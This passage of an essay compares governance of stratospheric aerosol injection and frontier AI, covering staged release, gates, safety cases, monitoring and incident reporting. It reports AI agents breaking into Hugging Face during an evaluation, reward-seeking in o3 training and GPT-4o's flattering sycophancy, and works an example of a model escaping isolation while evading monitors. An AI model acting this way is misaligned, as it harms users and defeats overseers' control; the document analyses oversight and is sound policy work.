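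Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and AI differ most clearly in whether people can withdraw from the experiment. A person who dislikes a new chatbot can stop using it, but nobody can opt out of a change to the atmosphere. Approval by a legitimate body is therefore far more important for SAI, because it has to replace the choice that individuals cannot make.

The difference is smaller when AI's effects on people other than its users are considered. If an employer screens CVs with a model, an applicant cannot opt out without withdrawing the application. A pupil cannot easily leave a class in which the others use AI. Hugging Face had no chance to withdraw from an evaluation it was not part of. Users' freedom to stop is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, and it gets weaker as more people and institutions rely on the technology.

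Small experiments can meet most of the conditions. The Arctic trial covers a limited area, has the consent of nearby communities, and must halt if monitoring reveals an unexpected effect. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* states that ARIA puts an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient, which gives residents something close to a veto. No one has worked out an equivalent for an intervention that affects everyone on Earth.

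## Staged release and the gates between stages

No limit on weight, duration or intent cleanly separates an experiment from a deployment, so some planners divide the whole path into steps. Staged release means widening use in steps, with evidence from each step informing the next. Staging only slows a release unless the steps are separated by stage gates, which are decision points with criteria set in advance.

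### When stages reduce risk

A staged release protects people only under certain conditions:

- The people in charge must be able to learn something at each stage about the next one.
- Harm must show before the next step. If a harm takes *L* years to develop, *D* to detect and *A* to act on, the stage has to last longer than *L* + *D* + *A*.
- Somebody must be able to say no, and must be willing to say it when the evidence is bad.

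The size of each step also matters. If *n* independent uses produce no serious failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A next stage *k* times as large would then produce at most about 3*k* failures on average, or about 30 for a tenfold increase and 3,000 for a thousandfold increase. This bound holds only if the new uses resemble the old ones, so it does not cover risks that appear only at larger scale.

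### Reflective's four phases

In September 2026 Reflective published a staged plan for research on SAI. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* divides 45 research activities into four phases:

| Phase | Main activity | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory studies and existing observations | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| 1 | Releases of about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide, to study droplets | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
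| 2 | About 25,000 tonnes in a season, perhaps repeated over several years, to study where the winds carry them | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| 3 | Monitored cooling of the planet | Ongoing | Not estimated |

The work before Phase 3 therefore takes 10 to 22 years and costs about $370 million to $1.36 billion, with at least 70% of the money going to Phase 2. Gruener, who presented the plan, calls the lower figures minimums. They assume that large, coordinated investment starts soon. Reflective calculated the times from the longest chain of dependent activities. In Phase 1, the droplet experiment takes three to five years, and modellers then need one to three years to put its results into climate models, which gives the four to eight years in the table.

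Reflective's *Building a field-wide plan for technical SAI research* proposes tests for two gates. It gives each uncertainty a priority based on how large the uncertainty is and how much it matters to a decision about deployment. Before Phase 2, researchers must reduce every high-priority uncertainty to medium priority or lower and make progress on the medium-priority uncertainties about impacts. Before Phase 3, every remaining uncertainty must be low priority.

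In its own database, Reflective expects real progress on monsoons, El Niño and crops only from at least 0.5 °C of cooling for at least 20 years, and nobody would cool the planet that much before Phase 3. If those ratings are right, the observations needed to pass the gate before Phase 3 could be made only after Phase 3 had begun. The judges would have to rely on better models, or decide that the remaining uncertainty matters less than they had thought. The roadmap does include three to five years of modelling work on monsoons and tropical circulation, and measurements from the earlier phases would make those models more credible, but the final decision to start cooling would still depend on trusting a model.

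Reducing uncertainty can also show that SAI is unsafe. If researchers became certain that it would ruin a region's harvests, they would have a reason to stop. Gruener's account of the gates covers this case because the judges would ask whether any scenario would reduce climate risks, as well as whether projections have improved. They would also ask whether the next phase would settle something that still matters, and whether the systems for running it responsibly exist. Unless every answer is yes, researchers repeat the work or the programme stops.

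Reflective does not want to decide for itself whether a gate has been passed. Gruener thinks that independent stakeholders should agree on the final criteria, and on how to judge whether they are met, before each new phase begins. Who these stakeholders would be is undecided. In the crisis simulations that ARIA funded, politics and strategic competition tended to drive the negotiations and the players often overlooked the scientific experts, which is a bad sign for gates that are supposed to depend on evidence.

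Reflective proposes no such test for the step from Phase 0 to Phase 1, when sulfur dioxide would first be released outdoors. This is physically reasonable, because ten tonnes cannot measurably change the climate. But opponents stopped SCoPEx and the Alameda experiment at about this point. The plan's criteria are strictest where the physical danger is greatest, and it sets none for the first outdoor release, even though public resistance has so far been strongest there.

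### A slow and adjustable start

Phase 3 would begin with a slow increase in injections, which operators could pause, adjust or reverse while comparing the results with predictions. David Keith and Douglas MacMartin (the MacMynowski who led the earlier study of a ten-year test) had made a similar proposal in *A temporary, moderate and responsive scenario for solar geoengineering* (2015). They would offset only half of the growth in human-caused warming influence after the starting date, change the amount as evidence came in, and plan to phase out the injections. They argue that predictions of some feared side effects, such as a large loss of rain, come from assuming that SAI would cancel all further warming, not from SAI itself.

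The planet is warming by about 0.25 °C per decade, so by rough arithmetic a "moderate" programme would be cooling it by about 0.125 °C after ten years. Given Reflective's range for cooling efficacy, that would take 0.7 to 1.8 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, rising to roughly 4 to 9 million after 50 years at the same pace. Even the larger amount is below the range in which simulations show much crowding among droplets, so such a programme might never reach the scale at which SAI is hardest to predict. This answers part of Robock's argument, because the planners choose how large "full scale" is.

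The slow start is less useful for revealing harm in time. Even if scientists knew exactly how fast the planet would have warmed without the flights, they would need about nine years to detect the cooling with 95% confidence against yearly variation of about 0.1 °C, and the injections would be growing throughout.

The effect on rain would take much longer to measure. At recent rates, offsetting half of the growth in forcing means adding about 0.025 watts per square metre of cooling a year, so the programme would need about 40 years to reach one watt. MacMynowski and colleagues estimate that even with a steady cycle of that strength, measuring the effect on Indian rain to within 50% would take about 50 years. An operator who wanted proof about rain before each increase would have to hold the injections level for decades while the planet went on warming. Starting slowly would therefore not reliably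 reveal a mistake before the next increase, and the case for it is mainly that it limits the damage.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Gruener compares the roadmap to a clinical trial, in which researchers learn everything they can at one scale before moving to a larger and perhaps riskier one. The philosopher Martin Bunzl had earlier contrasted geoengineering with medicine. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* quotes him in an extract from Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*. Bunzl argues that doctors can test a vaccine on one person without endangering anybody else, but nobody can "build a scale model of the atmosphere or tent off part of" it, so planners would have to go directly from a model to the whole planet.

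Reflective's middle phases show that the jump doesn't have to be quite so direct. But Bunzl is right about the more important difference, which is that even a small drug trial shows how the drug acts on a whole body, whereas a ten-tonne plume shows how sulfur behaves in a small volume of air. That is more like testing a drug on cells in a dish. The planet would receive its first substantial dose in Phase 3, with no other planet to test it on first.

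Vaccines also have risks that become clear only in wide use. In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. Doctors found that the vaccine caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Doctors could detect this risk within about a year because most infants had not received the vaccine and could serve as a comparison. Researchers studying solar geoengineering would have no untreated Earth to compare with the treated one. They also could not use one hemisphere as a control for the other, because injecting aerosols in only one hemisphere shifts tropical rainfall a great deal.

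Medicine can test a drug on a single patient through an "n-of-1" trial, in which a doctor alternates the drug with a placebo and checks whether the symptoms change in step. MacMynowski and colleagues suggested a similar test for the climate, turning the cooling up and down on a fixed cycle. But an n-of-1 trial works best for a stable illness and a drug that wears off quickly. The droplets would disappear in a year or two, but the oceans would keep responding for decades, and the climate would be changing anyway.

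Medical gates also have a long record of stopping drugs. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and a regulator outside the company decides whether to approve each one. A company that abandons one drug usually has others. No SAI programme has yet gone through a gate, so there is no evidence that the people running such a programme would accept a failure.

### Individual users and whole societies

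Staged release can test AI more fully than solar geoengineering, but less fully than a vaccine. A developer can give a new model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. This can reveal harms to individual users, such as bad medical advice or the effects of flattery, if the trial lasts long enough and measures the right outcomes.

Staged release doesn't work for effects that depend on how many other people use the model. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. A developer gives ten of them a model that writes excellent applications, and two of the ten are hired instead of the expected one. In the trial, the model appears to double people's chances. But if all 1,000 applicants use it, there are still only 100 jobs, so the average chance is still 10%. Employers may also stop trusting written applications, which the trial could not have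 shown.

Developers could reduce this problem by releasing a model to one whole community before another. Facebook did something similar, without intending an experiment, when it opened to one group of American colleges after another from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered release to compare colleges and found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived. But they published this result long after Facebook had spread around the world, too late to inform decisions about the next stage of the release.

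AI products make such comparisons harder because their output crosses borders. A country without access to a new model can still receive propaganda or software written with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks. In it, OpenAI says that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, are best handled by monitoring and other measures around the model, not by evaluating it before release. If so, a test before release can do little to stop a model from causing this kind of harm.

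### Staging the release: GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI has long defended releasing models gradually as a way to learn. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that nobody can predict every problem from theory or laboratory experiments, so developers must also test systems in the real world. The company's first prominent gradual release was GPT-2 in 2019.

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It published versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time between releases to look for misuse and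 work with outside researchers on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model.

The small versions were a reasonable guide to the large one, because all four versions did the same thing with different levels of skill. But OpenAI had less power to withhold the large version than it seemed. In August, two researchers at Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, withholding OpenAI's version would not have kept the ability from anyone. OpenAI also couldn't reverse any stage of the release, because people could download the parameters and keep them.

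Developers of today's leading closed models more often stage the release by user. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everybody, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

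The restricted stage gave defenders a head start of about two months, which was useful whether or not Anthropic learned anything. It was an incomplete test of public release, because organisations that want to repair their own software have little reason to try to trick the model into attacking somebody else's. Anthropic could learn from them what the model could do, but much less about whether the new safeguards would stop a determined criminal. It would have needed hostile testers to find that out. Two months is also too short to reveal slow effects, such as whether companies come to depend on a model they do not understand.

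OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the government's request, so an outside authority influenced the pace, which did not happen with GPT-2. But a request is weaker than a legal power to refuse, and limiting the number of customers protects people only from what customers do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from inside OpenAI. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. A gate before public release would not have checked that model.

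### Gates inside the company

Since July, OpenAI has put more of its gates before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must undergo a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Models then leave isolation so that staff can use them for ordinary work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this move as a large change in risk. Before the move, testers check how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying old programming sessions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes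 the results and reviews any alarms from the period of staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

More people use the model at each of these stages, but OpenAI sometimes runs larger groups of agents in research than the public would. It once assigned 10,000 agents to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The models staff use may also have more privileges than the ones the public uses. An AI developer may therefore need the strictest gate before a stage that involves very few people. SAI stages are easier to rank, because 25,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide is more than ten tonnes in every respect that matters to the climate.

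Limited staff use has already exposed one problem in time to stop it from going further. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. When a few employees used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The model had passed the previous gate even though it behaved in ways its makers did not expect. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its training and monitoring.

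In August OpenAI added a gate before its largest planned reinforcement learning run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company was holding back the run while it used smaller ones to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended. This approach depends on small runs predicting how the model will behave after the large one. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, which gives some reason to doubt that they can.

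### Safety cases

OpenAI wants stricter evidence at these gates, in the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries in which failures kill people. It requires a developer to show why the system is safe enough before proceeding, whereas an ordinary test lets the developer proceed unless the testers find something dangerous.

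OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make these documents full safety cases, but concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

A made-up example shows how such an argument can reach a reassuringly low estimate of risk by assuming that defences fail independently. Suppose that a model tries to break out of its isolated environment once in 10,000 runs, that the isolation stops 99% of attempts, and that monitors catch 99% of the rest. In a million runs, the expected numbers are 100 attempts, one escape from isolation and 0.01 undetected escapes. If the method that defeats the isolation also evades the monitors, the expected number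 of undetected escapes rises to one. A capable model may look for a method that defeats both.

Shared causes of failure are harder to test for in AI than in bridges or solar geoengineering, because an AI model can search for them. An experiment with sulfate droplets can expose an error that several climate models share. But even if an AI model fails to defeat two defences together in a test, the next model may find a method that the present one could not.

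### Shared thresholds between companies

A company that stops at its own gate may lose customers to one that does not. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for the leading developers to set the pace jointly and for governments to change those developers' incentives. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, made a more specific proposal in its *People must remain in control of the future*. They want people to keep control as AI becomes superintelligent, and give this as the reason both to go on building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

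According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on AI capabilities that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

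To measure progress they favour perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as a random choice among eight equally likely options.

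Developers can forecast a large model's perplexity from small models, which is a major advantage in a criterion for a gate. A gate based on perplexity could stop a large training run before it begins, while most tests of dangerous abilities come too late to do that.

But perplexity is a poor measure of danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making its base model any better at predicting text. Perplexity also depends on the text used, so companies would need a shared set that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) measured the company's models on its own code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people were worse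 at predicting text than even small language models, which were far less capable than people at most other things. Developers might still use perplexity to decide when to run more specific tests.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that can rise still restrains a company if somebody else decides when to raise it. But Downes has a point as long as the proposal doesn't say who would decide.

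### Who sets the criteria, and what follows a failure

| Plan | Who sets the criteria | Who judges | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective's roadmap | Reflective proposes them, for independent stakeholders to settle | The stakeholders would choose a process | Researchers repeat the work, or the programme stops |
| OpenAI's stages | OpenAI | OpenAI's own reviewers, with oversight from a board committee | OpenAI holds back the model or adds safeguards |
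| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Frontier developers, by agreement | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's arrangement has a practical advantage because its reviewers are already in place. Other large developers also review their own models. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes Anthropic sending high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind relying on internal councils. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the company policies it examined include conditions for halting development and deployment, but also let developers change the policies as they learn. It can be hard to tell whether a developer has changed a criterion for a good reason or for convenience, particularly after a model has failed to meet it.

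California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* meets this requirement. But OpenAI defines its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, partly by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It interprets its tests cautiously, treating a model's result as the minimum the model can do and sometimes assuming that a model has crossed a threshold if nobody can rule it out.

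Crossing a threshold usually leads to more safeguards rather than a refusal to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" level for hacking, so OpenAI required stronger protection and later released it. This can be reasonable, because a dangerous ability with good safeguards may do less harm than a weaker ability with none. The gate's reliability then depends on the quality of the evidence about the safeguards.

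OpenAI's board committee on safety and security is the body most clearly placed to halt a release, though Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, says it "supposedly" has that power. Outsiders have less power. In November four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Britain's AI Security Institute wants to help develop good practice but does not seek to impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

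Both Reflective and OpenAI allow another attempt after a failure, which is sensible if people fix the problem but risky if they just keep trying. Suppose a gate passes an unsafe system one time in ten. If a developer tries five times with changes that don't make the system safer, and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A judge can reduce this risk by using new tests after each failure, keeping a public record of every attempt and demanding stronger evidence each time. These rules would be easier to enforce for a 25,000-tonne release, which an operator could hardly attempt in secret, than for an AI model that a company can alter and retest overnight.

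## Monitoring: detecting harm and tracing its cause

A gate can stop a programme only if somebody notices that something is wrong. Detection means noticing an activity, such as aircraft releasing sulfur dioxide, or an effect, such as a cooler planet. Attribution means showing that the activity caused a particular harm, such as a failed harvest. For SAI, satellites could reveal a large programme within days, but establishing its effect on temperature would take years, and people might argue for decades about whether it had caused a drought. Monitoring AI doesn't follow this regular order. A developer can learn within days that its chatbot has begun to flatter people, while outsiders may not know what the company's own agents are doing.

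### Detecting the flights and the cooling

An SAI programme large enough to change the climate would be hard to hide. Cooling the planet by 1 °C would take well over a thousand take-offs a day, and satellites tracked the sulfur from Pinatubo's 1991 eruption around the world. Peterson also describes the activity as relatively easy to detect. A very small release might go unnoticed, but it would not change the climate.

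The effect on the climate takes longer to show. Labe, Barnes and Hurrell (2023), in *Identifying the regional emergence of climate patterns in the ARISE-SAI-1.5 simulations*, trained a statistical classifier to tell whether a year of simulated climate came from a world with SAI or one without. Using only land temperatures, it classified every year correctly from about five years after SAI began. In most regions the temperature difference was detectable within ten years, but changes in rain were harder to distinguish from natural variation.

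Identifying which kind of SAI somebody is using is even harder. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) compares five strategies in one climate model. Each starts in 2035, lowers the global temperature from about 1.5 °C to 1.0 °C above pre-industrial levels over ten years, and then holds it there. One injects at the equator, and three inject at 15°, 30° or 60° north and south. The fifth injects at several latitudes and is also meant to preserve the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles.

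The model had simulated each strategy three times, with different natural variation. Petchetti and Visioni gave their classifier yearly averages of temperature and rain for the globe and nine regions, along with polar sea ice. They trained it on two simulations of each strategy and tested whether it could identify the strategy in each remaining simulation from a single year's data. Rotating which simulations were held out for testing gave 15 tests for each year. Guessing would get three right, an accuracy of 0.20. In its best year the classifier got 13 right, or 0.87.

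The classifier could do well in one year out of 35 by luck. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the strategy labels 10,000 times and retrained the classifier each time. They set a threshold that only a fifth of these shuffled versions ever reached, and counted the strategies as distinguishable once the real classifier had exceeded it for two years in a row. With global and regional data together, this happened in 2043, eight years after the start. It took 10 years with regional data alone and 14 with global averages alone.

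Global temperature alone was almost useless. In its best year it identified 6 of the 15 simulations, and nearly half of the shuffled versions did at least as well in their own best years. Each simulation is designed to adjust its injections every year to keep the planet at the same temperature, so the differences between them have to be found in regional climates. No single regional measure was enough either. The best one, Antarctic sea ice, identified 9 of 15. A government that monitored only its own weather would therefore learn little, and would need data from other countries.

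The dates are uncertain because they depend on how the analysis was set up. Reasonable changes to how heavily the classifier relies on weak patterns moved the earliest date to 2039 or 2049. The equatorial and 60° strategies were the easiest to recognise, and leaving out either one delayed the result to 2051 or 2052. Stronger cooling also made recognition easier. A classifier trained on the 1.0 °C simulations recognised the multi-latitude strategy well when it held the planet at 0.5 °C, but not reliably at 1.5 °C, where the strategy had less warming to offset. A cautious programme that cooled the planet only slightly would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also give monitors the weakest signal.

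An uncoordinated programme would be much easier to recognise. Dong, Barnes and Connolly (2025) studied the first two years after one actor begins injecting without others' agreement. According to Petchetti and Visioni, Dong and colleagues could tell seven possible injection latitudes apart within about two years. The strategies differ more in that case because they don't keep the global temperature to a common target. The programmes that governments are most likely to approve would therefore be the slowest to check from the surface climate.

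All three studies tested their classifiers on simulated climates, and the real climate may vary differently. Real observers could also find the injection latitude more easily by looking at the cloud itself. The eight to fourteen years are more useful as an estimate of how long the effects of a choice of strategy take to become detectable in the climate people live in. A government that thought its neighbour's choice of latitude had dried its fields would have to wait at least that long for good evidence of a general pattern, and would still have to connect the pattern to its own drought.

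### Attributing a drought

Blaming SAI for a loss of rain requires choosing what to compare the rainfall with. Suppose a region gets 1,000 mm of rain a year before SAI starts and 950 mm twenty years later, and scientists estimate from models that it would have had 920 mm without SAI. Farmers have lost 50 mm compared with the past but gained 30 mm compared with the hotter world they would otherwise have had. An opponent of SAI could correctly cite the loss, and a supporter could correctly cite the gain. But the gain can only be estimated with a model, because nobody can observe the same world without SAI.

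A single drought is harder to attribute than a change in the average, since droughts also happen naturally. Climate scientists usually estimate how much the odds have changed. In a made-up case, a severe drought strikes once in 20 years without SAI and once in 15 years with it. The share of droughts that SAI adds is

(1/15 − 1/20) ÷ (1/15) = 25%

Nobody could tell which quarter of the droughts SAI had caused. It would also take a very long time to confirm the estimate from the weather record, because fifty years would bring about 3.3 droughts with SAI and 2.5 without, and chance alone easily produces a larger gap. The odds have to come from climate models, whose treatment of tropical clouds is one of the main uncertainties.

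Peterson writes that attributing climatic effects is slow, depends on the baseline and may be a decade away. Simulations broadly support that estimate for temperature, but it seems optimistic for rain in a single region. MacMynowski and colleagues calculated that even a strong test would need about fifty years to give a rough measurement of the effect on rain in India.

### Instruments and their owners

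A baseline has to be collected before the flights begin. Reflective's roadmap allows three to eight years to develop new systems for observing the stratosphere, and four to six for a worldwide campaign to measure its composition. If work on the observing systems began now, they would be ready between late 2029 and late 2034. Stardust, the company developing a proprietary form of SAI, wants its technology to be deployable by 2030.

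The roadmap also lists continuity in climate monitoring as a task with no end date. A gap between satellites does lasting damage to a record. If an old instrument fails before its replacement is working, researchers cannot run the two side by side, so a small jump in the data could reflect either a change in the atmosphere or a difference in calibration. A volcanic eruption during the gap would make the cause even harder to identify, because its sulfate would mix with the programme's.

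Whoever owns the instruments and the models will have considerable influence over who is blamed. Peterson reports that companies are already positioning themselves to provide attribution. In December 2026, Kushnir and three co-authors argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, published on the law and policy site Lawfare, that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools any decision would need. One co-author, Amyad Spector, co-founded Stardust. The company has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, according to Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*.

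Using manufactured particles has some technical merit, because monitors could in principle recognise them wherever they turned up, whereas sulfate from an aircraft looks much like sulfate from a volcano. This would help monitors follow the material, but not determine whether it had caused a drought. A company that sold both the cooling and the means of measuring it would also be evaluating its own work.

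Stardust's critics have affiliations too. HeraldNet's *‘Dimming’ the sun is a bad idea; tech bros make it worse*, an opinion piece, reports that David Keith and Daniele Visioni dismissed claims of an inert stratospheric particle as "nonsense". Visioni co-wrote the study of the five strategies and is head of data at Reflective, which wants outdoor experiments with sulfur dioxide to go ahead. Stardust's chief executive replied that he is committed to transparency and that doubters should wait for the published evidence. Reflective's *Workshop Report* on commercial actors recommends more public funding and international collaboration as a counterweight. For monitoring, that would mean public satellites and open data, so that a country that distrusts the operator could analyze the data itself.

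### The GPT-4o update

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers knows exactly when it changed the model, can examine many of the conversations that followed, and can restore the old version. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, was therefore close to a best case for monitoring.

The earlier tests had missed the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty) in check. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release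 measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy put the users themselves at risk.

Users quickly reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

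OpenAI's response took five days from the start of the release:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** User feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
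- **Tuesday 29 April:** Sam Altman announced that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports.

Five days is very fast compared with anything SAI monitors could manage, though ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time. That speed was possible because the change was sudden and a user could see it in a single conversation. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it published its account. If each had made the model slightly more flattering, users might never have complained all at once.

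OpenAI had also detected only a change in the model's behaviour. To find out how many people made a bad decision because of the flattery, it would have had to learn what they did after the chat.

### Harms that take years

OpenAI acknowledged that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. That is a better measure than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it can miss harm because people can be satisfied for years with something that harms them.

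Mental-health crises among chatbot users show how hard it is to infer a cause from alarming cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them spiralling. The chatbot may well have caused these cases, but they cannot show how common the harm is. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a serious mental-health crisis in a given week for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million ChatGPT users there would be 500,000 crises a week, so reporters could find many distressed users even if the product were harmless. If it raised the risk by 2%, it would cause 10,000 more crises a week, and these would look like the others.

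A controlled trial could separate the crises chatbots cause from those that would have happened anyway, but it would have to be enormous. One crisis per thousand people each week is about 5% a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.1%, researchers would need around 750,000 people in each group, and one group would have to avoid chatbots for a year. Comparing users with non-users would not isolate the effect of chatbots, because people who are already lonely or anxious may be more likely to confide in one.

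Declines in skill are hard to measure because there is usually no baseline. A software company knows how much code its programmers produce with AI, but rarely how well they would now do without it. Measuring a decline requires tests of those people, or very similar ones, from before they started using the tools, and more than a billion people have already started. Schools could still compare classes that adopt AI at different times, but pupils who have used it since learning to write can't be compared with their earlier selves.

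Employment has the opposite problem. Governments have counted jobs for decades, so the baseline is good, but many things change employment at once. If companies hire fewer junior programmers in a year when interest rates rise and work moves abroad, the total does not show how much of the drop AI caused. Employers' explanations are also unreliable, because a company that has lost customers may prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient.

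AI products also change faster than researchers can gather evidence about any of these harms. A researcher who follows users for two years is studying the combined effect of several models, most of which the developer has already replaced. AI researchers start with far more possible comparison groups than climate scientists do, but they lose those groups as more people adopt AI.

### Duties to report incidents

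Regulators have concentrated on sudden and severe events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers four kinds of event:

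- death or injury after somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

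The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

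These rules will speed up communication once somebody has connected an AI model to a harm, but they do little to help anyone make that connection. The GPT-4o update would not have qualified in California unless it had contributed to a catastrophe or met one of the other narrow tests, and in Europe somebody would first have had to link it to a serious injury. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Nobody was physically hurt, so in California it would probably have to count as deception of the developer, and lawyers could argue about whether the evaluation had been designed to provoke that deception.

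Since the 1970s, American law has required people who modify the weather to report their activities to the federal government, whether or not anything goes wrong. Such a duty is well suited to stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), because its harms take so long to attribute. California has a partial equivalent for AI, which requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

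### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

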